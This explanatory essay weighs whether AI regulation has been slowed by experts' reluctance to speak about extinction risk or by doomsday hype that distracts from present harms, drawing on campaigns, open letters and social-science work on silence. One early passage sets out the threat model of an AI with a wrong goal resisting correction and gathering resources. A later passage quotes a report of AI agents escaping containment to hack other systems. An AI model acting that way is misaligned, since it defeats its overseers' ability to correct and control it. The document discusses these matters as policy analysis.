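# Is AI regulation held back by public silence or by distracting hype?

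## What is the disagreement about?

Many researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), but disagree about why binding rules have been slow to come. Some think too few people know, or will say publicly, how dangerous advanced AI could become. Others think talk of human extinction has distracted from problems that legislatures could deal with now. The disagreement became public in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and resumed much more loudly in September 2026.

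An existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that philosophers also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an irreversible dystopia, though in public argument the term nearly always means extinction. They describe two ways it could happen. People might use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by designing a pathogen deadlier than any natural one, or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Writers who fear the second usually assume superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. They argue, roughly, that nobody can specify exactly what they want a machine to do, and that staying switched on and gathering resources will help a machine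 achieve whatever goal it ends up with. A machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore tend to resist correction, and if it were far more capable than its makers, they would probably fail to stop it.

Present harms are the harms that AI systems already cause or are about to cause: biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes (realistic fakes of a real person's face or voice), lost jobs, and harm to children.

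In political science, an issue's salience is how important people think it is compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety, in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures opinion but doesn't show how many of those people would rank AI above rents or hospitals when they vote.

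### Two accounts of the obstacle

People who hold the silence account say that most voters and lawmakers have never heard that leading AI scientists take extinction seriously. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the lobbying plan of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that most of the lawmakers his group meets know nothing of superintelligence, and that persuading them once they know is the easiest step. On this view, experts bear much of the blame. They soften what they believe because they fear falling outside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians think they can support without looking extreme. Politicians who hear only the softened version treat AI as an ordinary industry asking for ordinary paperwork. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in MIRI's *A case for courage,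 when speaking of AI danger* that people should say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often", and that politicians will respond.

People who blame distracting hype argue that the public hears plenty about AI danger, but mostly about the wrong danger. They say identifiable companies are already taking people's work without permission, displacing jobs and filling the internet with rubbish, and that familiar legal tools could be applied to them. In their view, talk of a machine that might kill everyone shifts blame from the companies to the machine, makes the products look more powerful than they are, and gives a platform to the people who sell them. The BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) argues that doomsday warnings sell so well that misinformation and lost privacy come to look trivial beside them. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College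 London, warned in a passage that appears in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that if regulation rests on a fantasy of the future, "we lose sight of where the real power lies". This kind of distraction is called crowding out, which happens when one issue gains attention, money or legislative time and another loses out as a result.

Both groups mostly want regulation. Soares asks for "regulations with teeth", and Stilgoe wants governments to do the hard work of governing the technology that already exists. They disagree about whether public silence or distracting hype is holding regulation back. This matters in practice because following one side's advice means making the mistake the other side describes. For example, an advocate who has ten minutes with a senator has to decide whether to mention extinction.

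Many people think both kinds of harm deserve attention. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), an essay for TIME, researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who take the extreme risks seriously, argued for discussing both. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who side with the critics of doomsday talk, wrote in Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) that a civilisation should be able to handle more than one problem at a time.

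### The people who want fewer rules

Opponents of strict regulation also complain about hype, and their complaints are easy to mistake for the distraction account. President Donald Trump has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and warned that reining in AI would help China, according to Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026). Soares quotes two politicians who argued against regulation on other grounds. Senator Ted Cruz thought regulation would put the United States behind China, and J. D. Vance thought it would protect the largest technology firms from new competitors.

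What speakers want the law to require of AI companies next is a better guide to their position than what they complain about, because people who disagree about regulation can make similar complaints. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, among the sceptics because he said that current problems deserve full attention and doubted futuristic predictions. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and one of the best-known critics of extinction talk, says something very similar. She also wants laws that hold the builders of AI systems, including Meta, responsible for what their products do.

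### Which rules?

"Regulation" covers several things in this dispute, and people often argue past each other because they have different ones in mind.

Some proposals put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. These rules bind a few companies, however customers use their products. The standard example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill. Soares, sounding disappointed, writes that it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it even so. ControlAI asks British lawmakers to support binding regulation of the most powerful systems, and Alfour counts 112 who had done so by February 2026.

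Other proposals regulate how AI is used, placing the duty on whoever deploys it in a sensitive setting, such as an employer whose software marks down résumés that look female, or a company that offers a chatbot to children. In February 2026, 33 members of the House of Commons signed a motion asking the government to restrict chatbots according to the risk of mental harm, so that children could access only those suitable for their age. A sceptical commenter under *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* responded to Alfour's numbers by pointing out that roughly as many members of the Commons had signed this motion as had signed ControlAI's statement on superintelligence.

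The most drastic proposal is to halt development. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute counts about 134,000 signatures. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a ban of his own, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

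People who blame public silence tend to press for duties on frontier developers or a halt to development, while people who blame distracting hype tend to press for rules on how AI is used. But this division isn't strict. Gebru and her co-authors have also asked that developers disclose their training data and model designs, which is a duty on developers, though its purpose has nothing to do with extinction.

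### How the quarrel arose

The first document in the disagreement was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that they were not asking anyone to withdraw products already on the market. Their worries ranged from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. They also wanted new regulatory authorities, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media, and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

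Within days, on 31 March, Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023). The institute behind the letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in its first footnote. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, and with its statement that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But they objected that fearmongering about imagined digital minds overshadowed all of this, and that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. The last charge goes too far, since the letter has passages on propaganda, jobs and liability, but it is fair about exploited workers and appropriated data, which the letter leaves out. Mitchell was blunter in an interview for Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign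 citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

In mid-May, two Oxford scholars, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), were still asking people to focus on current problems instead of science fiction. Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*. In one sentence, its signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the first day, including Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

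The center's stated purpose seems to match the silence account. Its staff wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. They also wanted to create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. A scientist may worry privately but keep quiet for fear of looking foolish to colleagues who, unknown to her, worry too. A public list of names removes that fear by showing her that others share her concern. In a post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers added that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window. The press release also called it crucial to address the harms that people were already experiencing, but the statement itself does not mention them.

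Reporters asked the same day whether the warning was all marketing, as in the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). A day later, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the executives who had signed were still running their data centres if they thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. In June, the journal Nature published an editorial against doomsday talk. Price and Connelly (2023) disputed the editorial in July in *Nature and the Machines*.

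The positions were settled by then, and they had barely changed when an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September 2026 put human extinction back on front pages. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) gave the familiar reply that such warnings distract from lost jobs and the environmental damage of data centres.

### Four claims that evidence can test

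Both accounts are stories about cause and effect, and between them they rest on four claims.

The silence account requires that people have not heard of the danger. But a person can have heard of it without ranking it high among their concerns, or can rank it high and suppose that nobody else does. Alfour means that people don't know about the danger, while the Center for AI Safety had in mind people who knew and kept quiet. The answer may also differ between voters and lawmakers, and between 2023 and late 2026.

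The distraction account requires, to begin with, that hearing about extinction lowers people's concern for present harms. That is a claim about individual minds, and researchers can test it by showing some people warnings of extinction, showing others something else, and comparing their answers. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the claim. Attention is not always a fixed quantity, they argue, and a very large risk may lead people to think about smaller ones along the way. (Risto Uuk, one of the authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the doubt comes partly from an interested party.)

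Even if ordinary people can worry about two things at once, a legislature has limited time. The distraction account therefore also includes the claim that lawmakers neglected present harms because of extinction talk. But that neglect could have had another cause. For example, a parliament that passed no law on biased hiring software may have been influenced by the software's vendors.

Finally, the case for plain speaking depends on public attention leading to law, and so, at least in part, does the critics' case. If attention rarely leads to legislation, neither breaking the silence nor a year of misdirected attention would make much difference to which laws pass.

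Evidence about these four claims does not settle the separate question of whether AI could cause human extinction. Estimates of that risk vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10 percent within a decade, while Michael Vermeer of the Rand Corporation calls such figures prophecies that rest on untestable assumptions. People's views on the danger tend to predict which account they favour, but either view is compatible with either account. Soares, for example, describes a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, and who concluded from its defeat that a slightly weaker version might have passed.

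## Who says society has been too quiet, and what kind of silence do they mean?

People who blame silence for weak regulation mean different things by it. Some accuse experts of understating what they believe. Others say that policy organisations avoid the word "extinction", or that nobody ever told lawmakers about the danger. Another claim is that many ordinary citizens may worry about AI without realising that most other people do too. Any of these could be true without the rest, and they call for different remedies. For example, a briefing helps a minister who has never heard of superintelligence, but it won't get a scientist who has worried about it for ten years to say so when a minister asks.

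### Experts who soften what they believe

In his essay on courage, Soares complains that experts are too quiet about their fears of AI. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official, who already had the larger worry the guests were holding back, answered, "My worries are much bigger than that", and went on to talk about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

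Soares thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an expert sounds ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, people treat the belief as shameful. They are more likely to treat it as a serious threat if she plainly does so herself. In his view, she can still be polite and tell a senator that he is free to disagree, as long as she names what she actually fears. Soares also thinks that half-measures make people suspicious. Someone who expected everybody to die would hardly ask for annual safety reports, so a politician who gets that request from a worried expert concludes that something else is going on.

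Soares's evidence is mostly anecdote. In 2025 he and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By his count, they approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and celebrities they cold-emailed seldom replied. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is filtered, and his essay also asked readers to preorder the book. People who praise a book about a danger also don't necessarily support a law against it.

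There is better evidence that experts were once afraid to speak up. PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development, quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune on its page *Psychology of x risk*: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". The group also recalls that people laughed, on camera, when someone first brought up extinction at the White House. A scientist watching that would have had reason to expect ridicule for raising the same concern.

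### Policy organisations that avoid the word

Alfour's complaint in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* is mainly about organisations. He uses "the Spectre" to describe a habit that he thinks has run through the field for a decade, in which people who fear extinction keep finding worthwhile things to do that don't involve telling anyone about it. An engineer joins the safety department of an AI company or a group that tests models. A policy specialist joins a think tank that almost never mentions extinction to officials, and a philanthropist pays for all of this. Alfour grants that each choice is defensible, but he says that together they caused the public and its representatives to hear about the danger ten years late. He also faults his own group, ControlAI, which campaigned on deepfakes before it had the money to concentrate on superintelligence.

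MIRI's communications manager had made a similar accusation two years earlier, writing in MIRI's communications strategy that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private, "but in public, they say the watered-down version" (MIRI, 2024). MIRI refuses to do the same because it thinks ordinary political bargaining weakens bills. It wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it believes politicians will pass something that drastic only if they understand that the alternative is the death of everyone, including their own children.

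Both accusations come from groups describing their rivals. Charbel-Raphael Segerie's account is more useful because he describes his own conduct. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk, and in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) he argues that the field should move effort from research to advocacy. He warns readers that he has "skin in this game", which he calls either a conflict of interest or two years of data. Both descriptions are fair, because his think tank would gain if funders took his advice, but he has also met with policymakers himself.

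Segerie reports that CeSIA took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he now regrets. He also describes a joint submission to an international consultation, drafted by around ten civil society organisations. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross, yet the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The drafters worried that an official who disagreed about one risk would throw the letter away before finishing it. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission naming the risks. Segerie calls the others thoughtful people making a defensible bet. Similarly, a commenter on Soares's essay said that a policy report written mostly in 2023 met heavy resistance behind the scenes to printing "extinction" or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches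 humans across most mental tasks).

Segerie also tried to measure the silence. His team searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found "cyber" in 518, biological risk in 32, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. He takes the low numbers as a sign of self-censorship. However, the team matched exact words. After a reader checked the submissions, Segerie added that about 7 percent raise some concern about losing control of AI, though still under 1 percent mention extinction or anything like it. A larger problem is that a word count can't distinguish organisations that hide a fear from those that don't have it. On Segerie's account, the ten groups with the joint letter were hiding a fear, but most of the other 1,500 may have been writing about what concerned them.

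### Lawmakers who were never told

Alfour's plan for reaching lawmakers has four steps: attention, information, persuasion and action. ControlAI gets attention by advertising to the public and sending politicians unsolicited emails. To inform politicians, staff brief them in person, and the document Alfour shares most often is the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. By persuasion, he means getting people to care. He finds action hard because a legislator can do little alone, so his staff have to work out a suitable action for each one.

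He says that ControlAI in effect skips persuasion, which he finds the easiest step because lawmakers want to stay alive like everyone else. If that is right, organisations that worry about the Overton window are working on the wrong problem, and should first make sure that every politician has heard about the risk of extinction and think about compromises afterwards.

The claim is less bold than it sounds because Alfour defines persuasion narrowly. One reader objected that persuasion usually means convincing someone that a thing is true, whereas Alfour uses it to mean only getting them to care. Almost anyone who believes that a technology may kill her children will care. Getting her to believe it is harder, and Alfour puts that step under "information", as if a lawmaker who had heard the case would accept it. The public, at least, seems hard to convince this way. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*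 (2025), which reports message tests on 1,063 people, found that existential risk performed worst of all the themes in every demographic group. ControlAI points to the lawmakers who have signed its statement, though its critics dispute how much those signatures mean.

Segerie agrees that lawmakers don't know enough, and he ranks their progress in levels. At Level 0, a policymaker knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At Level 1 she is convinced of it, at Level 2 she actively works on it, and at Level 3 she keeps going even when it requires sacrifice or leaves her isolated. His meetings with senior policymakers typically start below Level 0, and he guesses that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached it. The United States Congress is further along. Forty members, about 7 percent, have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control,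 and he counts roughly three at Level 3.

He most wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people who matter most worldwide, including the advisers who draft laws, the officials who enforce them and the journalists who explain them. Extrapolating from his own diary, he estimates that most of them have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

Segerie and Alfour disagree about persuasion. Segerie cites an experiment by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, a barely noticeable shift. He reasons that if a careful personal conversation can do no better than that, half an hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing. He argues that people change their minds after hearing the same thing several times from independent sources, so telling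 every lawmaker once, which is roughly what Alfour recommends, would be only the beginning.

Lawmakers may also ignore superintelligence for reasons other than ignorance. Segerie concedes that some officials have discussed it and dismissed it. He also reports that the American policy writer Dean Ball left the 2026 AI summit in Delhi thinking that policymakers had heard of AGI but regarded it as an American imperialist idea that was slightly discrediting to mention. Soares met members of Congress who praised his book in private but would not endorse it in public. Those members are in the same position as the frightened scientist, and they would learn nothing new from another briefing.

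### Worried citizens who think they are alone

One commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people already had serious concerns about AI, and that the real problem was that they didn't know they were a majority. Another replied with a poll in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 12 percent disagreed. He said he was confused because people who didn't want AI to kill everyone seemed to be both a tiny minority and a majority.

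Social psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations like this, in which most members of a group privately hold one view but believe that most of the others hold a different one. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term in 1931. Pluralistic ignorance can arise without anyone lying, if each person keeps quiet and assumes that the others are quiet because they have nothing to say.

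The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described in the 1970s how such a mistake could grow, and called the process the spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions seem to be gaining support. Those who think their own opinion is losing support speak up less. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, which makes others who hold it more reluctant to speak. A view could disappear from public conversation this way without anyone abandoning it.

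The economist Timur Kuran studied people who go further than keeping quiet and, under social pressure, publicly express preferences they don't hold. He calls this preference falsification. The guests at Soares's dinner came close to it if they feared extinction but talked about Iran instead. It does more damage than silence because it gives others false information. A politician at that table would have thought the guests had ordinary worries about weapons.

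These ideas fit the silence of frightened experts, worried citizens and the members of Congress who liked Soares's book but would not endorse it publicly, but they don't fit the lawmakers Alfour describes, who have never heard of superintelligence and so have no opinion to hide.

### Ten people and their thresholds

Kuran and the sociologist Mark Granovetter both used thresholds to explain why a group can stay silent for years and then suddenly talk. Suppose ten scientists in one department all privately think AI could cause human extinction. Each has a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. One has a threshold of zero and will speak even if no one else does. The next needs one colleague to speak first, the next needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine.

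The scientist with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the scientist with threshold 1. Now that two have spoken, the third speaks as well, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

If the scientist who needed one predecessor is slightly more nervous and needs two, the first scientist still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else now needs at least two people to go first. The other nine stay silent, even though their opinions are the same as in the first case. A visitor to both departments would report that the first agrees AI is dangerous and that the second has one eccentric who thinks so.

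| Thresholds of the ten scientists | How many speak in the end |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |

The third row illustrates the argument for courage. It starts from the silent department, but the most cautious scientist decides to speak regardless of what the others do, so her threshold falls from 9 to 0. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the two who were waiting for that many, and the rest then follow. Any one of the nine could have started this by making the same decision. A public list of signatures, such as the one under the extinction statement of 2023, can have the same effect.

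In the last row, two people speak unconditionally and the other eight each wait until three others have spoken, so nobody joins the first two. Whether real departments or parliaments resemble the third row or the fourth depends on thresholds that nobody has measured, and people can't always report their own. In the example, all ten people also already believe in the danger. If seven of them didn't, at most three would speak, however brave they were. The example also leaves out ridicule. If colleagues laugh at the first person who speaks, as people did at the White House, the others may raise their thresholds.

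A group can also change its mind gradually. Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts about the embarrassment of worrying over AI, thought that a group could become much more accurate without crossing a threshold or producing common knowledge. Evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few individuals take a social risk, "making the way less embarrassing for others".

### Do people underestimate how worried others are?

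The claim about citizens is the easiest to test. A researcher would ask a representative sample how worried they are about AI and what share of the population they think is worried, then compare the answers. No published study seems to have done this for concern about AI, let alone for fear of extinction.

The closest research points the other way. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI*, in the Journal of Applied Social Psychology, reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive other people were about AI, and this made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If asked about danger, the same people might well overestimate how worried others are, in which case there would be no hidden majority of worried people staying quiet. But a person may like using a chatbot at work,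 fear what its successors will do, and misjudge how her neighbours feel about both. The samples were also small, and the research was about adopting AI rather than its dangers.

For a measured case of pluralistic ignorance on a political issue, we have to look to climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber surveyed a representative sample of 6,119 Americans for *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022). Between 66 and 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, but respondents underestimated that support by nearly half, so they mistook a majority position for a minority one. Some 80 to 90 percent of them made this error, including people who favoured the policies.

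Evidence of the effect on conversation comes from research on a different subject. In studies with 5,448 participants, Isenberg and Brauer (2024) found that Americans vastly underestimate each other's support for diversity and inclusion. How much people underestimated it was correlated with how often they talked about diversity, and those who underestimated it more were less likely to confront discrimination. The causation could run in either direction, since people who seldom discuss a subject have little chance to learn what others think. In two further studies with 723 people, showing participants national poll results corrected the mistake.

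If worry about AI works the same way as worry about climate change, publicising a poll would be an easy remedy, and nobody would have to risk a career. But the analogy is weak, because Americans have argued about climate change for decades and most have a settled view. Many people who tell a pollster they are worried about AI may have formed that opinion during the call. Someone who thinks her neighbours don't worry much about AI may therefore be right, even if most of them would choose "concerned" in a poll.

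### Was there a silence at all?

The complaint about silence may seem odd given how much news coverage AI risk has received since 2023. That year, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by critics of the extinction warnings, described "a frenzy of concern" after the release of ChatGPT. The people who complain of silence noticed it too. In an update on its mission, MIRI (2024) wrote that there had been "a lot more discussion of extinction risk" and that the Overton window had moved in many groups, which it credited to developments such as ChatGPT. One of Soares's critics likewise attributed the new openness in Washington almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. If they are right, advances in AI have done more to end the silence than any expert who spoke out.

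Defenders of the silence account can reply that extinction is still a small part of what people say about AI. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Why We Should Pay Attention* makes that claim, though its abstract cites no count of news coverage. Both sides could be right, since there can be many articles about extinction even if they are a tiny share of all articles about AI. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* points out that expert views have repeatedly made headlines while the public's views have received less attention. A reader could therefore know what Geoffrey Hinton fears without knowing what their neighbors think. Heavy coverage makes it hard to believe that voters have never heard of the danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they know about one another's concern.

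A second doubt is whether soft language is cowardice, as Soares calls it, since some people speak softly because they are unsure. In the discussion under his essay, he suggested that people get so caught up in arguing whether the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent or 90 that, when an official asks how bad things look, they talk about that uncertainty and forget to say they are quite sure the present race is reckless. A participant replied that someone who puts the chance at 25 percent can't honestly announce that AI development is ridiculous and should stop, at least without saying what a movement to stop it should aim for, because such a movement might make many possible futures worse. The participant drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's rule and did not foresee what would replace it.

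Soares may still be right about some people. Another participant admitted that many people in the field would like AI development to stop, if it could be done well, but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. Still, observers can't easily tell whether someone is silent out of fear or doubt, and they sometimes guess wrong. When Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, published an update to the *International AI Safety Report* in October 2025, the campaigner Connor Leahy found it disheartening that superintelligence and existential risk were missing. Segerie cites the omission as an example of self-censorship. Yet Bengio had signed the extinction statement under his own name two years earlier. An official report with many contributors has to stay close to what they can agree on, so its caution is weak evidence of what Bengio is afraid to say.

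The objection most relevant to regulation came from a reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, who divided political actions into fake and real. The reader argued that getting a politician's attention and telling her about the danger may be enough to make her sign a vague statement, but that she has to accept the worldview behind a law before she will pass one that stops companies from making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public commitments, each harder and more important than the last. He conceded little else, though he asked the reader for a better account of what makes an action real.

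Soares recalls advising the drafters of SB 1047 to write openly about extinction, while warning them that this would probably make the bill less likely to pass. He thought it would improve the public conversation and make the law matter far more if it passed. He adds that, after several years, hindsight may have affected his memory of the advice.

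## Who says extinction talk is a distraction, and how would it block regulation?

The best-known statement of the distraction account is a June 2023 Nature editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race one another to build AI, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over which rules to write. Other critics have suggested further ways extinction talk could hold back regulation. These suggestions need different kinds of evidence, and some can't be true of the same politician at once.

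### The critics of 2023

Meredith Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and is president of the Signal Foundation, the nonprofit behind the messaging app. Google pushed her out in 2019, partly because she had organised employees against a contract to build software for military drones. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to warn about extinction, she told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. That June she warned that the industry could gain too much influence over AI rules, and said that meaningful regulation would come from "the people who are most at risk of harm", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. She put her hopes in privacy laws and labour organising. She also told The Atlantic that the AI apocalypse was a "ghost story" that diverts attention from the problems regulation needs to solve, according to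 a passage reproduced on the personal site fromjason.xyz.

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, criticises the focus on existential risk in her book *Unmasking AI* (2023). She and Deborah Raji had earlier tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and found that companies named in a first audit had since reduced their errors on dark-skinned women. The critics want more work like this because it measured a specific harm and the companies responsible reduced it.

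Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote DAIR's reply to the pause letter, later published a book against AI hype, *The AI Con* (2025), with the sociologist Alex Hanna. They treat predictions of doom and paradise as two forms of the same hype.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* with Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher. They argued that people misusing AI would endanger everyone long before AI did so by itself. They also guessed that most signatories of the extinction statement thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could predict. If so, governments should first deal with harms that need no such advance. They thought extreme risks should be discussed but shouldn't dominate the conversation.

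Four AI researchers, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, made the fullest version of the argument in their Noema essay. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, and write that most people who raise the alarm are probably sincere but haven't considered the side effects. They want some research on extinction to continue, and object only to making it a global priority alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so at least one defender of the distraction argument works at one of the companies that its other defenders want to regulate.

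### The critics since 2025

At the Paris AI summit in 2025, governments turned away from the existential risks that earlier summits had focused on. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) called this "all to the good" for the time being, because resources were limited and other harms were more urgent. (The commentary discloses that Meta gives Brookings unrestricted funds, though Brookings says donors don't influence its findings.) This ranking rested partly on a forecast that dangerous AI was far off. In July 2025, the commentary said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. That forecast has aged badly, which weakens the case for treating other harms as more urgent. By September 2026, Wired, as quoted by Science and Culture, was describing "genuinely stunning advances"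 and swarms of agents that had escaped containment to hack other systems.

AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously but blames a kind of moral calculation for making them override everything else. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp trace this calculation to longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Suppose an action has a 1 percent chance of saving a trillion future lives by preventing extinction. Multiplying the two gives ten billion lives saved, more than the number of people now alive, and no rule against biased hiring could match that. They conclude that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

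This is a good objection to people who reason that way, but many who fear extinction don't rely on the trillion. If Evan Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10 percent, the expected loss is more than 800 million of the eight billion people alive today. Müller and Spielkamp also complain that people who assume superintelligence is coming treat a political choice as a fixed fact. That may be true of some company executives, but it hardly applies to campaigners who want to ban superintelligence.

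Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement (CGTN, 2023, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*). After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Marcus defended him against attacks on his character but argued that a decade of extinction warnings had made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful (Marcus, 2026, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*). Marcus still wants regulation. In October he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

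### Finite attention

The Noema essay gives the simplest explanation of how the distraction works. People and institutions have limited attention, and governments pass only so many laws a year. People also take cues from one another about what to notice, so public attention tends to gather on one subject. If that subject is extinction, an official who might have worked on biased hiring software works on superintelligence instead.

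They add that work on extinction takes effort away from present harms, whereas work on present harms also reduces the danger of extinction. For example, defences against today's AI-assisted scams would also make it harder for a future AI system to manipulate people. A rule written for superintelligence may do nothing about present harms, or may even make them harder to address. Limits on publishing AI models openly might help keep a dangerous system under control, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

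Brauner and Chan, who fear extinction, agree that work on current problems could help prevent it. The reverse may also be true. If a government hired inspectors to check whether frontier models could help someone make bioweapons, the same inspectors could check the models for bias.

Whether extinction talk takes time from present harms can depend on whether we count hours or share of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliamentary committee spent 10 hours on AI last year, 8 on present harms and 2 on extinction. This year extinction gets heavy news coverage, and the committee spends 30 hours on AI, 12 on present harms and 18 on extinction. Present harms have fallen from 80 to 40 percent of the committee's AI time, but they have gained four hours. If the committee had been unable to find more time for AI and had spent 4 of its 10 hours on present harms, their share would also have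 fallen to 40 percent, but they would have lost four hours.

| | Hours on AI | Hours on present harms | Hours on extinction | Share for present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| This year, if time for AI grows | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| This year, if time for AI is fixed | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

The distraction account is right only if extinction talk makes a committee spend fewer hours on present harms than it otherwise would have. Suppose a committee spent eight hours on them one year and 12 the next, but would have spent 15 after the arrival of ChatGPT if there had been no extinction talk. The talk then reduced the time spent on present harms by three hours, even though that time rose by four from one year to the next. So a rise in hours doesn't refute the account. A fall in present harms' share of the committee's time isn't enough to confirm it either, because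 drafting a bill on hiring software takes a certain amount of work however long the committee spends on other things.

A subject's share of attention does matter if the legislature will pass only one AI bill a year, because the subject that ranks second gets no bill, however many hours the committee gave it. The Noema article may be making a similar point when it says that governments pass a limited number of laws.

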